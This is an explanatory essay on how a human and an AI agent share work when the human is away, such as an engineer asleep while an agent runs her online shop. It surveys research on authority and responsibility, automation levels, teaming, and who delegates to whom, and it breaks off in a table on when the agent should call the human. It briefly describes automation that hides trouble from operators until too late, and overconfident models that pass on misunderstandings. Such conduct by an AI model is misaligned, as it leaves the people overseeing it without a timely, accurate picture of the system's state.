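# Symmetric human-AI collaboration with the human outside the loop

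## What does it mean to share work with an AI while staying outside the loop?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools or acting in the world. Usually a person sets the task and the agent carries it out. In symmetric human-AI collaboration, either party can give the other a task, check the other's work and, within limits, take over or refuse. The human is outside the loop when the agent runs for long stretches and nobody follows what it does. This combination has no settled name, but researchers have studied parts of it for decades under headings such as supervisory control, adjustable autonomy and mixed-initiative interaction. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues list these and other rival labels in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*.

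Suppose an engineer and an AI agent look after an online shop. Both work on it during the day. At night the engineer goes to bed and the agent runs the shop alone. It watches the error rate, restarts servers that hang and undoes software updates that cause problems. It can wake the engineer by phone, and it puts whatever can wait on a list for the morning. The list includes jobs for her, such as calling the payment provider about a recurring fault. Each reviews the other's changes before they go live, and either can block a change the other has made.

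### Control, ability, authority and responsibility

It is not obvious who is in charge of the shop at three in the morning, because "in charge" can mean any of four things that Flemisch, Heesen and colleagues (2011) distinguish in *Towards a dynamic balance between humans and automation*. Control is actual influence on how a situation develops. It normally requires a loop, in which an actor perceives what is happening, selects an action, acts, and perceives the result. Ability is the means to run that loop well, including time, tools and staff as well as skill. Authority is permission, which the designer of a system usually grants in advance. Responsibility is both a duty that someone assigns beforehand and the account that others demand afterwards.

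Authority has two levels. Control authority is permission to exercise a given share of control, and change authority is permission to alter the shares. Flemisch and colleagues illustrate the difference with HAVEit, a European research project on highly automated cars. In normal driving, only the driver could change the car's level of automation, though the software could suggest a change. Similarly, the shop's agent has wide control authority over servers and updates but narrow change authority. It can ring the engineer and ask her to take over, but it cannot take on customer refunds, even if they are piling up.

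People settle most of this before the work starts or after it ends. Flemisch and colleagues stress that this is true of any automated system. It matters more when the human is absent during the work, because she can't settle anything then.

The four concepts come with a consistency rule:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

It is unwise to give actors permission to control more than they can handle, and it is unfair to hold them responsible for anything they lacked the permission or ability to control.

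To apply the rule to the sleeping engineer, suppose she needs fifteen minutes after the phone first rings to give a useful command. At ten past three, a faulty update starts charging customers twice and does all its damage within five minutes. She formally has full authority over the shop all night, but during those five minutes she has no ability to control it, because she perceives nothing and couldn't act in time even if she did. Her authority therefore exceeds her ability. If her employer blames her for the double charges, her responsibility also exceeds her ability, and the case comes close to the extreme that Flemisch and colleagues describe, where the automation does the entire control task and the human keeps all the responsibility.

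The employer can repair this in at least two ways. It can reduce her night-time duties to what she can do: set the agent's limits in the evening, keep the phone on, and read the log at eight. Or it can extend what she can do by having the agent postpone any change it could not later undo, so that a fifteen-minute delay does little harm. The same rule applies to the agent, which should have permission only for the repairs it performs reliably. Its share of responsibility is harder to assign. Flemisch and colleagues assign it to the people and organisations behind the machine, but for some harms there may be no one it seems fair to blame (a responsibility gap).

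Designers sometimes break the rule on purpose. The HAVEit car could take over in an emergency because the driver would react too slowly, but the law at the time required that the driver keep the right to override it. The engineer's right to overrule the agent, which she keeps even while asleep, is the same kind of exception. The inequality also compares things that have no common unit. Courts may divide blame into percentages after an accident, but Flemisch and colleagues admit that before one, people describe the division in words. So the rule is useful for spotting mismatches but not for calculation.

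### Absence, inattention and symmetry

People who discuss "the loop" tend to mix up a system's design, its overseer's state of mind, and the relationship between the human and the AI.

The terms for the design are common in the debate about autonomous weapons. A weapon with a human in the loop selects targets and uses force only on a human's command. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while an operator watches and can override it. With a human out of the loop, it acts without any human input. Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024), in *Human control of AI systems* (*AI and Ethics*), complain that nobody has paired these categories with a practical account of what each involves in a given setting. Machine-learning researchers add to the confusion by using "human in the loop" to mean people whose feedback improves a model. The shop is a slightly mixed case, because the engineer is out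 of the loop until the phone rings and cannot put herself back in to deal with a problem she has not heard of.

The out-of-the-loop problem is a condition of a person. An operator who has lost track of the situation notices a fault late or cannot respond to it. This can happen under any design. An engineer who approves forty changes in an afternoon without reading them has lost track of the work, even though the design puts her in the loop. If she instead spends the night outside the loop and reads a good log in the morning, she may still understand the state of the shop quite well, though accidents such as the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447 are a warning about people who must take over suddenly.

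Symmetry concerns what each party may do with the other's work, and it is separate from whether anyone is in the loop. A washing machine runs with nobody in the loop, but its relation to its user is entirely one-sided. Two programmers who share a keyboard have a highly symmetric relation, even though both are in the loop.

Collaboration can be symmetric even when the human is outside the loop, because people who share work seldom share control at every moment. Flemisch and colleagues give the example of two pilots. One flies the aircraft while the other assists, and to swap roles one says "I take control" and the other answers "You have it". Control is unequal at any given moment, but the pilots share it over the whole flight. The night shift is symmetric in the same way, because the engineer and the agent each hand control to the other over the course of a day. At eleven at night the engineer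 hands the agent the shop and a set of limits, and at eight in the morning the agent hands back the shop and a list of jobs.

It is debatable whether limits that someone sets at eleven still count as control at three. Van Diggelen (2019), in the slides *Applying team design patterns to achieve meaningful human control*, counts them. He says human influence can work within seconds or with a delay of hours to days, and through policy, training and organisational design as well as live commands. He calls the slow end "before-the-loop". But he also requires, among other conditions, that the human can predict how the system will behave and how its surroundings will affect it. An evening instruction is therefore control only to the extent that the engineer can foresee what the agent will do with it. "Restart servers, undo today's updates, touch nothing else" comes much nearer to meeting that condition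 than "Keep the shop up", which fails it.

Sharing work through handovers can also fail at the handovers. If the engineer believes the agent is watching the payment provider, but the agent's task list assigns that job to her, neither does it. Flemisch and colleagues call this a control deficit. If both take on the job, the result is a control surplus, and they may undo each other's repairs. In cars the deficit is more dangerous, since a car that nobody steers may crash. It is probably also more dangerous in a shop at night, when no colleague is around to notice that nobody is watching.

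The comparison with pilots has limits, because a co-pilot sits within arm's reach and the captain can take the controls at any time. Flemisch and colleagues also warn that the co-pilot metaphor leads people to expect human qualities of a machine, and they offer a more asymmetric pair as well, a horse and its rider. The horse is stronger and faster, and in an emergency it may react before the rider has seen the danger. The rider usually has more authority, can steer closely with a tight rein or loosely with a slack one, and keeps most of the responsibility even when the rein is slack. On the night shift, the engineer and the agent exchange tasks and reviews like two pilots, but their authority and blame are divided much more like those of a rider and horse, with the engineer exerting very little control over the work as it happens.

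### Why one scale of automation is not enough

The best-known description of how people and machines divide work is a list of ten levels of automation that the engineers Sheridan and Verplank drew up in 1978 for remotely operated undersea machines. In the version that Tsamados and colleagues reproduce, the levels are roughly:

| Level | Division of work |
|---|---|
| 1 | The human does the whole job and leaves only its execution to the computer |
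| 2 | The computer helps by setting out the options |
| 3 | The computer also suggests one option, which the human may ignore |
| 4 | The computer selects an action, and the human may or may not take it |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves |
| 6 | The computer selects an action and tells the human early enough to stop it |
| 7 | The computer does the whole job and reports afterwards |
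| 8 | The computer does the whole job and reports only if the human asks |
| 9 | The computer does the whole job and decides what to report |
| 10 | The computer decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to report it |

In the shop, restarting a server is a level 7 job, so the agent does it and the engineer reads about it in the morning. Deleting customer records is level 5, so the agent waits for her approval. The same agent therefore works at two levels in one night, and a phone call at ten past three can move a task from one level to the other. Someone using the scale could handle this by rating each task separately and updating the ratings.

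Mutual delegation is harder to fit into the scale. At every level, the human and the computer divide a job between them, and the human approves the computer's action, is told about it or is not told. No level has the computer assign the human a job, review her work or reject her change. The scale also doesn't account for change authority. Two companies that require an agent to get approval before deleting records would both rate a 5, even if one of them lets the agent waive the requirement when the engineer doesn't answer the phone.

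The list has drawn other criticism. Tsamados and colleagues cite researchers who found little empirical validation for it, and one who objected that it ignores moral responsibility and changes of level during operation. Sheridan himself said in 2000 that he was surprised at how seriously people had taken the levels, as quoted in Shneiderman's *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020).

Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, has a more basic objection. A single line from human control to computer automation implies that more of one means less of the other, and he thinks designers have wrongly accepted that trade-off. He puts human control and automation on separate axes instead, and recommends that designers aim for high values on both when tasks are complex and poorly understood. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026), a review of sixty years of work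 on the subject, gives the example of a digital camera, which automates a great deal while the photographer still decides what the picture looks like.

On this chart, the shop at three in the morning seems to fall in the corner with high automation and low human control. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) treats that corner as a design fault, giving the example of a trading algorithm that could destabilise a market before any trader can react. Shneiderman is more permissive. He puts airbags, pacemakers and anti-lock brakes there because they must act faster than a person can, but he calls for extremely careful design, extensive testing and monitoring in use. Restarting a server resembles an airbag in being a narrow task that engineers understand well, unlike diagnosing an unfamiliar fault in the payment system. If the evening limits count as control, as van Diggelen would allow, part of the agent's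 night work moves up towards the corner Shneiderman prefers, where automation and human control are both high. Two axes are better than one, but both still describe the human's control over the machine, so the chart leaves out the agent's review of the engineer's changes.

### Supervising a machine or teaming with it

The levels draw on an older idea, supervisory control. In Sheridan's definition, a human gives a computer goals from time to time, the computer does the continuous work of sensing and acting, and the human monitors it. The supervisor's job has five steps: plan the task, instruct the computer, watch it, intervene when necessary, and learn from the experience. If the human is away from eleven until eight, nobody watches the agent, and the human can intervene only if it calls.

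Tsamados and colleagues think supervision works poorly even when the supervisor is watching. People who only watch lose track of the situation. Changes in the environment disrupt a fixed division of tasks. Operators come to trust a system that has performed well for a long time, and designers pay more attention to technical faults than to legal and moral ones. Tsamados and colleagues think AI systems built on foundation models (large general-purpose models trained on broad data) make these problems worse. Such systems process too much too quickly for a person to follow, and their behaviour varies so much that a supervisor may not know what abnormal behaviour looks like. They are also bad at recognising tasks they can't do, which is a serious weakness in an agent that is supposed to call a person when it meets one.

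Tsamados and colleagues propose human-machine teaming instead, in which the parties assign and reassign roles as the work goes on and both produce the result. They call the supervisor's corrections "negative control" and want to replace it with "positive control", where the human contributes steadily to what the system does. They set four requirements. The parties need a shared picture of the task and of each other's roles and limits. They need channels for reporting changes in their own state. They need commitments, in which one party locks in a course of action so that the other can rely on it and notice any departure. And they need conventions, which may grow out of repeated work together. For the shop, this could mean an agreed definition of an outage, a morning log, a promise by the agent to leave the database alone until eight, and a habit such as ringing twice when the matter is urgent.

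This account of what is wrong with supervision is persuasive, but there is much less evidence that teaming does better, as Tsamados and colleagues acknowledge. They cite a review of 76 empirical studies, which found that researchers had worked mainly in laboratories, with simulations and computer games. Most such studies are also short. Researchers on teaming have also focused more on performance than on control.

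Teaming is also hard to apply to the night shift because positive control requires more human involvement, which the night shift reduces. One definition that Tsamados and colleagues quote requires that the human can intervene in the machine's processes while they run. Commitments and conventions hold up best while the engineer is away overnight, because the parties can settle them beforehand, but the shared picture starts to go out of date as soon as she leaves.

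### Tool or teammate

Some researchers doubt that a machine can be a teammate. Tong traces the disagreement to the early 1960s, when J.C.R. Licklider hoped people would think with a computer as they think with a colleague, and Douglas Engelbart set out to build systems to amplify a person's own intellect.

*Ten challenges for making automation a team player* (Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2004) gives the fullest account of what a machine would have to do. Klein and colleagues argue that joint activity among people has four requirements. People must agree, often tacitly, to work towards shared goals and prevent breakdowns in coordination, an agreement the paper calls the "Basic Compact". They must be able to predict one another's actions, and to redirect one another as conditions change. They must also maintain common ground, the knowledge and assumptions that they share and know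 they share.

At an army exercise, a critical event appeared on a large shared display, but the brigade commander still telephoned one of his staff because he could not tell whether the man had seen it. By that standard, an entry in the agent's morning log is not common ground until the engineer has read it and the agent has some sign that she has. The Compact also requires a party that is about to drop out to say so. Aircraft automation has failed to do this. It can compensate for ice on a wing without telling the crew until it reaches the limit of what it can correct, leaving the pilots with an aircraft in trouble and little warning. The earlier paper *How to make automated systems team players* (Christoffersen and Woods, 2002) reduced the demands on the machine to two, that users can see what it is doing and will do next, and that they can redirect it easily.

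Klein and colleagues wrote that no automation of their day or on the horizon could enter fully into such a compact, and that future agents might manage it the way a young child or a novice does. They also cited Charles Billings and David Woods (a co-author of the paper), who held that an inherent asymmetry in coordination skills between people and machines would always cause trouble for mixed teams. Some of this is dated, since agents now take instructions and give reports in ordinary language, which few could do in 2004. But Klein and colleagues also warned that the more a system adapts to its operator, the harder it becomes for the operator to predict, and that still holds.

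Shneiderman rejects the whole aim and states flatly that computers are not teammates or collaborators. He argues that computers have strengths people lack, such as enormous databases and superhuman sensors, and that designers who try to make them imitate a colleague are likely to waste those strengths. He would rather have "supertools" and remotely operated devices. In a book extract published as *Hitting the Books*, he takes up the ten challenges directly and asks whether designers can deliver the perfect teammate or whether users will end up misled and disappointed. In slides from 2021, he adds that only humans are legally and morally liable.

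The replies mostly criticize the choice between tool and teammate. *Tools or Teammates?*, a 2023 post on a forum for human-factors researchers, reports the common counterexample of search-and-rescue dogs, which lack human understanding but which few handlers would call tools. Bruni et al., who build human-machine systems, call the debate "quite sterile" and propose the metaphor of a sidekick.

The example of the dog is a good answer to the claim that a teammate must have a human mind, but it doesn't address Shneiderman's point about liability, because a dog can't be held legally liable. That point seems right whatever we call the machine, and it is consistent with assigning the machine's responsibility to the people behind it.

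The two camps are closer on design than they sound. Much of what Klein and colleagues require of a team player, such as showing its status and accepting redirection, would also improve a tool. A tool doesn't have to obey every command, either. Shneiderman cites with approval the jet-engine interlock that blocks reverse thrust until a sensor in the landing gear detects the ground. An agent that holds back the engineer's faulty update does a similar job with more discretion. The morning list is harder to reconcile with his view. A car's service light also gives its owner a job, but its designers decided in advance when it would come on. The shop's agent chooses which problems to leave for the engineer and which to handle itself, and she has to rely on that choice without having seen what happened overnight.

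## Who should decide which of the two does a task?

Delegation means giving another party a task together with the authority to carry it out. The shop's agent delegates to the engineer when it leaves her a job for the morning, just as she delegated to it at eleven. In one experiment, people and an AI did far better together when the AI decided which of them did each task than when the people decided.

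### What a delegator hands over

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind try to describe delegation in general terms. The delegator and the delegatee can each be a human or an AI. Most of the literature is about people delegating to AI, but the three researchers think that AI delegating to another AI, or to a person, deserves as much attention. Delegation usually runs one way, but they also allow for two parties delegating to each other, as the engineer and the agent do.

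In their account, a delegator splits a job into parts and also passes on authority and responsibility. The parties agree on their roles, their limits and who is accountable for the outcome. The agent on the night shift needs both authority and responsibility. If the engineer gave it the work of managing updates but no authority to undo one, it would have to call her whenever an update failed. If she gave it the authority but no duty to use it, a failed update could sit until morning without anyone having neglected anything.

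When the engineer and the agent assign each other jobs, her employer can hold her responsible for the jobs she receives but can't do the same with the agent. Suppose the agent puts six one-hour jobs on her morning list, all due at nine. She is now responsible for more work than she can do, and the agent that assigned it can't share the blame.

Tomašev and colleagues list eleven properties of a task that are relevant to the decision, including its complexity, its cost, its duration and how much success depends on taste, but they don't rank them. When nobody is watching the work, three seem to matter most: criticality (how bad the consequences of failure are), verifiability (how easily and cheaply someone can check the result) and reversibility (how far someone can undo the effects).

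Restarting a hung server does well on all three properties. Changing the order of the shop's search results is easy to reverse, but it may take weeks of sales figures to tell whether it helped. An email to every customer is easy to check but can't be unsent. The agent can still do something irreversible fairly safely if an automatic test can check it beforehand, and it can do something hard to check if the engineer can undo it when she notices a problem. Verifiability is worth less than usual when the human is away, because a check at eight comes too late to prevent irreversible harm at three.

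Tomašev and colleagues want tighter limits on authority for irreversible tasks. If a task is hard to verify, they want either a more trustworthy person or AI to do it, or more expensive oversight. They add that for high-stakes work, a human may be cheaper than an AI once the cost of monitoring the AI is included.

They also warn about the "zone of indifference", the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking. An AI model typically complies with any request that doesn't trigger its safety filters or break its system instructions, so a misunderstanding can pass down a chain of agents without any of them questioning it. They want agents to recognise when a permitted request is ambiguous in context, and then challenge it or ask a human. The engineer also has a zone of indifference, which is probably wide when she is working down a list at eight in the morning.

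All of this requires the delegator to know which tasks it can do well itself. When researchers compared humans delegating to AI with AI delegating to humans, the outcome depended largely on whether the delegator knew this.

### An experiment in both directions

Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, in *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, had people and an AI classify photographs. In August 2018 they recruited 449 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and gave them all the same 100 images of animals and everyday objects. Participants picked one of ten labels for each image, with example pictures to help them, and earned 50 cents plus 5 cents for every correct answer. The AI was GoogLeNet Inception v3, an image classifier that gives each label a score, roughly its estimate of the chance that the label is right.

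One group of 149 people classified every image themselves. Another 154 could press a button to pass an image to the AI. They knew the AI's overall accuracy but didn't see its answers, and they earned 5 cents for a correct answer whether it was theirs or the AI's. In the reverse arrangement, called inversion, the AI kept an image if its highest score was at least 0.717, the average accuracy of the people working alone. Otherwise it passed the image to one of 146 other participants.

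| Arrangement | Images classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Humans alone | 71.7% |
| Humans who may delegate to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| AI that may delegate to a human (inversion) | 87.0% |

The button improved people's results by about two points, which could be due to chance, and they still did worse than the AI. Inversion beat the AI by ten points, even though people were on average worse than the AI at the task. Only 3 of the 146 pairs did worse than the AI alone.

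Inversion worked because people and the AI made different mistakes and the AI's scores gave a fair idea of where its mistakes were. Its average best score was 0.769, and it got 77 images right. A human partner only had to be better than the AI on the images where the AI's score was low. If the pairs had always known who would get each image right, they could have reached 89.9% accuracy, so a one-line rule captured about three-quarters of the possible gain. The exact cut-off hardly mattered, since any value between 0.65 and 0.81 kept accuracy above 84%.

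However, the people in the inversion group classified all 100 images, just like the people working alone, and the researchers calculated afterwards what each pair would have scored if the AI had passed the person only the hard cases. The 87% therefore measures how good the division of work was, but not how people react to receiving only hard cases from software.

Fügener and colleagues later repeated the exercise with images of lower resolution than the AI had trained on. The AI's accuracy fell to 54%, against 48% for people alone. With the best cut-off, inversion still raised the pair's accuracy to about 63%, again by calculation. So the AI didn't need to be very good at the task, as long as its scores separated its better guesses from its worse ones.

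### Why people delegated badly

The obvious explanation is that people dislike handing decisions to a machine. They may also not know a good rule for delegating, or be unable to tell which images they will get wrong. To distinguish between these explanations, Fügener and colleagues recruited 453 more participants and asked them to rate their certainty about each image from 1 to 4. Some had only the button for delegating. Others were also advised to delegate any image they rated below 4. For the rest, the software delegated those images automatically.

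People followed the advice, delegating 34% of the images instead of 13% and choosing the ones they found harder. But accuracy rose only slightly, from 74.8% with the button alone to 76.7% with the advice. Even automatic delegation reached only 77.5%, which was not statistically different from the accuracy of the AI alone.

The problem was that people's certainty ratings reflected difficulty only on the easier images. On images that fewer than 70% of people classified correctly, certainty had no clear relation to difficulty. People felt about as sure of an image that a fifth of them could classify as of one that more than half could. Fügener and colleagues call the missing ability metaknowledge, or knowing what you know. Without it, a participant can follow a sensible rule and still keep the wrong images.

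Feedback didn't help either. In another study with 289 people, about half saw the correct answer and the AI's answer after every image. This group delegated 12.4% of the images, compared with 12.0% for the others, and was not significantly more accurate.

Fügener and colleagues' conclusion that people were not averse to using the AI seems premature. In the main experiment, someone who delegated all 100 images would have scored 77%, three points more than the average person who chose when to delegate. In the feedback study, people got only about 54% right, yet half of them delegated no more than one image in a hundred. Poor judgement of hard images can't easily explain why people who repeatedly saw their own errors still did almost all the work themselves. Some may have rushed, since the study took place during the pandemic, when accuracy on Mechanical Turk fell.

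Users of newer AI tools also misjudge delegation. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), participants who felt comfortable delegating to AI were much more confident in their finished output (a correlation of 0.68), but their output was no more complete or valid than anyone else's. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports that people overestimate the benefits of AI on simple tasks. Neither finding suggests that people have learned to delegate well through everyday use.

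### How people respond when an AI assigns the work

In *Human-AI Collaboration*, Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment with 196 participants in which an AI model delegated part of a task to them. The participants' performance and satisfaction with the task both improved. According to *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review of empirical studies, both improved whether or not people knew that an AI was delegating.

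Hemmer and colleagues attribute both improvements to self-efficacy, a person's belief in their own ability to do the task. That is plausible if the AI hands over cases that suit the person, who then succeeds repeatedly. It would be less plausible if the AI handed over whatever it found hard, including cases that nobody can solve. An agent that gives the engineer only the tasks it has failed at may lower her self-efficacy, even if that division of work is the most accurate available.

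### Do current language models delegate well?

Both experiments used image classifiers, and Inception v3 dates from the mid-2010s. A classifier does one narrow job and outputs a confidence score. A language-model agent has no comparably reliable score for a twenty-step repair, and Tomašev and colleagues note that current models tend to be overconfident even when they are wrong. Agents may therefore lack the reliable confidence estimate that made inversion work.

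*Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests four language models, including OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol, in a small maze. The model and a human each control a figure, and the team finishes when either figure reaches the exit. Only one figure moves per turn, and the model decides which. It can move its own figure or give the human the move, with or without suggesting a direction. In some games the human starts two steps nearer the exit, in some the model does, and in others they start equally far from it. The model's prompt includes the map but not which figure is nearer.

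GPT 5.6 Sol and Qwen 3.8 27B always took the first move when the human had no advantage. When the human was nearer, they gave the human the first move in 82.5% of games. Command A+ behaved similarly. Command R, which could solve only 22% of the mazes alone, involved the human without any sensible pattern, and did so more often when neither was nearer than when the human was. Li and colleagues conclude that how often an AI involves people is a poor measure of collaboration, because an agent may ask often out of good judgement or incompetence.

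The three stronger models delegated sensibly here, though not perfectly. GPT 5.6 Sol solved every maze by the shortest route when working alone, but in 7 of the 40 games where the human was nearer, it set off along its own longer route. The models also kept some control when they delegated, because they always told the human which way to go when giving away the first move.

The evidence is thin, because the four human players all helped write the paper. The maze also leaves out what people found difficult with the photographs, which was estimating where they were likely to be wrong. The model sees the whole map, so it can find out who is nearer by counting steps. A good result in the maze is therefore weak evidence of how well an agent would estimate its own chance of error when facing an unfamiliar payment fault.

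### An AI that decides how many radiologists look

The largest test of AI allocation is MASAI, a randomised trial of 105,934 women aged 40 to 74 in Sweden's national breast-cancer screening programme. In standard double reading, two radiologists examine every mammogram. In MASAI, an AI first scored the mammograms of about half the women from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. Two radiologists still read those that scored 10, but only one read those with lower scores, as described in AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

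If a tenth of women score 10, the rule cuts the average number of readings from 2 to 1.1, or by 45%. The actual cut was 44%, and radiologists detected 29% more cancers, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports that the rate of false positives was no higher.

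Detecting more cancers does not by itself show that screening has improved, because some of the extra ones might never have caused harm. The final results therefore concern interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due, or within two years. Gommers and colleagues published these results in *The Lancet* in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, according to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026).

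AusDoc's headline reports this difference as a 12% reduction, but the trial doesn't establish that AI-supported screening lowers the rate. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening is not appreciably worse than double reading, and it did. With about 53,000 women in each group, the rates correspond to roughly 82 and 93 cases, a gap that chance alone could easily produce. AusDoc also reports 21% fewer large tumours among the interval cancers and 27% fewer of certain more aggressive types. These results are encouraging but involve even smaller numbers.

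Halving the human readings for most women without making the results worse is still a considerable achievement. It also supports letting software assign high-stakes expert work, provided that a person still looks at every case. At least one radiologist looked at every mammogram, so a woman whose score was too low lost only the second reading. The night shift does not meet this condition, because nobody looks at a fault until eight if the shop's agent wrongly decides that it is minor.

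### Is a pair better than its better member?

The broadest evidence is less favourable than the common assumption that a human and an AI together will outperform either alone. *Human-AI Collaboration* (Weiss, 2026) opens with that claim and gives the example of a doctor who combines expertise with a model's predictions.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 effect sizes from experiments. Humans and AI together did better than humans alone by 0.63 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Adding a human often made a good AI's results worse. In the 249 cases where the AI was better alone, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. On tasks with images, the combination did about as well as the better of the two alone.

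The photograph experiment produced both patterns with the same images and classifier. People with the button scored three points below the AI, and inversion scored ten points above it. An average over many experiments therefore doesn't limit what a well-divided task can achieve. But given that average, anyone who expects to improve results by adding a human to a better AI, or an AI to a better human, needs evidence for it if they don't have a good way of dividing the work.

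Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, attribute the mixed results of earlier studies either to the human and the AI knowing too many of the same things or to people being unable to judge when the AI was reliable. Their solution is to have people judge the AI's reliability in advance, for whole types of case. They tried this on the moderation of online comments. Participants searched comments for a keyword, looked at how the model classified them, and decided whether to trust it on comments containing that word. The model then acted alone only on comments containing the keywords for which participants had decided to trust it.

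The 240 participants were crowdworkers, not moderators, but their rules still made the model more precise, meaning that a larger share of the comments it flagged were toxic. The rules improved the model even when it had trained on different data, but it beat a plain keyword filter only when it had trained on comments from the same source.

This suits someone who is about to go to bed. In the evening, the engineer can look through last month's incidents and let the agent undo updates to the product pages but not to the checkout, so she doesn't have to guess at three in the morning whether she or the agent would handle a fault better. But limits based on an ordinary month may not suit the night of a big sale. Lai and colleagues found the same weakness with unfamiliar data. Within the limits, the agent still needs a way to decide when to call her.

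Weiss recommends that people who delegate routine tasks keep reviewing at least a sample of the output, because otherwise they lose touch with how the AI produces it. For the engineer, that would mean reading some of the successful repairs as well as the list of problems.

### What happens to people who take orders from software

Fügener and colleagues present inversion as good for workers because the AI takes the boring images and leaves people the interesting ones, so it resembles an assistant more than a boss. They acknowledge that people lose some control, because the AI decides when to ask them.

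Software already assigns many people their tasks. In ride-hailing and logistics, algorithmic management systems allocate and sequence jobs, set performance targets and enforce rules of behaviour. Tomašev and colleagues cite a growing body of research that links these systems to worse jobs, stress and health risks. They conclude that AI systems currently delegate to people without taking their welfare into account.

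It is hard to say how much of that harm comes from the software, because the companies choose the targets and set the pay, and a human dispatcher enforcing the same terms might do similar damage. But Hemmer and colleagues ran a single experiment, while this research concerns people's livelihoods, so this research is the better guide to what years of such work might do to someone.

Economists have long used principal-agent theory to study people who delegate to someone whose interests differ from theirs. Its usual remedies are incentives and monitoring. In *Task delegation from AI to humans*, Guggenberger, Lämmermann and colleagues (2023) used a literature review and interviews to study cases where an AI delegates to a human. They found tensions specific to this arrangement and argue that the classical remedies don't cover them.

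Symmetry partly answers the objection, because the engineer can refuse a job, give it back to the agent, or change the limits the following evening, while a driver has little say over how the dispatch software works. These options protect her only if she has the time and standing to use them. If her employer counts every job she returns as a failure, her position is much closer to the driver's.

Another worry is that the AI will take the work people like and leave them to check its output. Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, studied whether managers would take this into account. They asked 800 people and 21 language models to play a manager who assigns tasks to a human worker or an AI. The manager knew how accurate each would be, and how much the human would enjoy the task compared with their other work. Collins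 and colleagues then fitted this model to the choices:

Pr(assign to human) = σ(b₀ + b₁(x_h − x_AI) + b₂e)

Here x_h and x_AI are the accuracies of the human and the AI in percentage points, e is the human's relative enjoyment on a scale that reaches 100, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The ratio b₁/b₂ is the number of points of enjoyment that offset one point of accuracy. For the 200 people who heard nothing about the stakes, it was about 3.5, so if the AI was ten points more accurate, the human's relative enjoyment had to be about 35 points for the manager to overlook the difference. People gave more weight to sparing a worker a task they would dislike than to giving them one they would enjoy.

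For the other 600 people, the rate rose from 3.0 for low-stakes tasks to 6.1 for high-stakes ones. The language models moved in the same direction, but much further. Of the 21 models, 17 gave enjoyment more weight than people did at low stakes, and 19 gave it less weight than people did at high stakes. For 11 of them, the fitted model at high stakes always favoured the more accurate worker when accuracy and enjoyment conflicted.

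The workers were imaginary, and the result affected no one. But if models behave the same way at work, an agent might respect the engineer's preferences on quiet nights and drop them once its instructions describe the shop as critical. An employer who wants those preferences to count would have to write them into the limits.

### Which decisions people want to keep

People care about more than accuracy and enjoyment when they decide what to hand over. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults between April and July 2026 for *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*. For nine scenarios, one from each of nine areas of life, each person rated how much of the task an AI should do if it could do all of it. On a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (everything), travel averaged 2.40, communication 2.37 and workplace tasks 1.96. Mental health and emotional support had the lowest average,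 1.51, and almost a third of answers in that area were 0.

Trust in the AI predicted these answers most strongly. People also wanted to delegate more when they had already used AI for the task or expected to save money, and less when they worried that automation would make life less fulfilling. Concern about privacy varied a lot between areas but made no difference once Wheeler and colleagues accounted for the other factors. Most respondents were positive about AI and considered themselves knowledgeable about it, so the wider public may want to delegate less.

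Wheeler and colleagues cite an audit by Shao and others of 844 tasks in 104 occupations, in which workers most often preferred an equal partnership with AI. For nearly half of the tasks, they wanted more human involvement than experts considered technically necessary. *Human-AI Collaboration: Trade-offs Between Performance and Preferences* (2025), a study with 287 participants, similarly found that people prefer an AI teammate that tends to defer to them and lets them contribute. People may therefore not want to work with a system that divides work purely by accuracy.

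Many of Wheeler and colleagues' respondents described, in their own words, what the researchers call bounded autonomy, in which the AI does much of the work and the human keeps the important decisions. One wanted an AI to find and coordinate appointment times but to ask before confirming any. The label may make this wish seem more common than it is, because only 8.8% of the answers explicitly asked to keep review, approval or the final decision. Far more asked for help with a task (66%) or for the AI to carry it out (48%), and some asked for both.

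People who want to approve changes also can't easily do so while they are asleep. The agent can prepare a change at three in the morning and wait until eight for the engineer to confirm it. That delay hardly matters for an appointment, but it is very expensive when a fault is charging customers twice, and she may prefer to let the agent decide.

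## When should an AI working alone call the human in?

At three in the morning, the shop's agent can decide alone, leave the matter until eight or phone the engineer. A call wakes her and delays the shop, so the agent should call only when her judgement is likely to be enough better than its own to justify both.

### A rule for calling

Suppose the agent has found a fault and must choose a repair. Let p be the probability that the agent chooses wrongly, and q the probability that the engineer does so after a call. L is the loss from a wrong repair, and c is the cost of calling, including any damage the fault does while she wakes up and reads the log. Acting alone has an expected loss of pL, and calling has an expected loss of qL + c. Calling is therefore better when

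(p − q)L > c

The values below are purely illustrative, with L at $10,000 and c at $200.

| p | q | (p − q)L | Expected loss if the agent acts alone | Expected loss if it calls | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.01 | $300 | $400 | $300 | Call |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | $100 | $200 | $300 | Act alone |
| 0.04 | 0.03 | $100 | $400 | $500 | Act alone |

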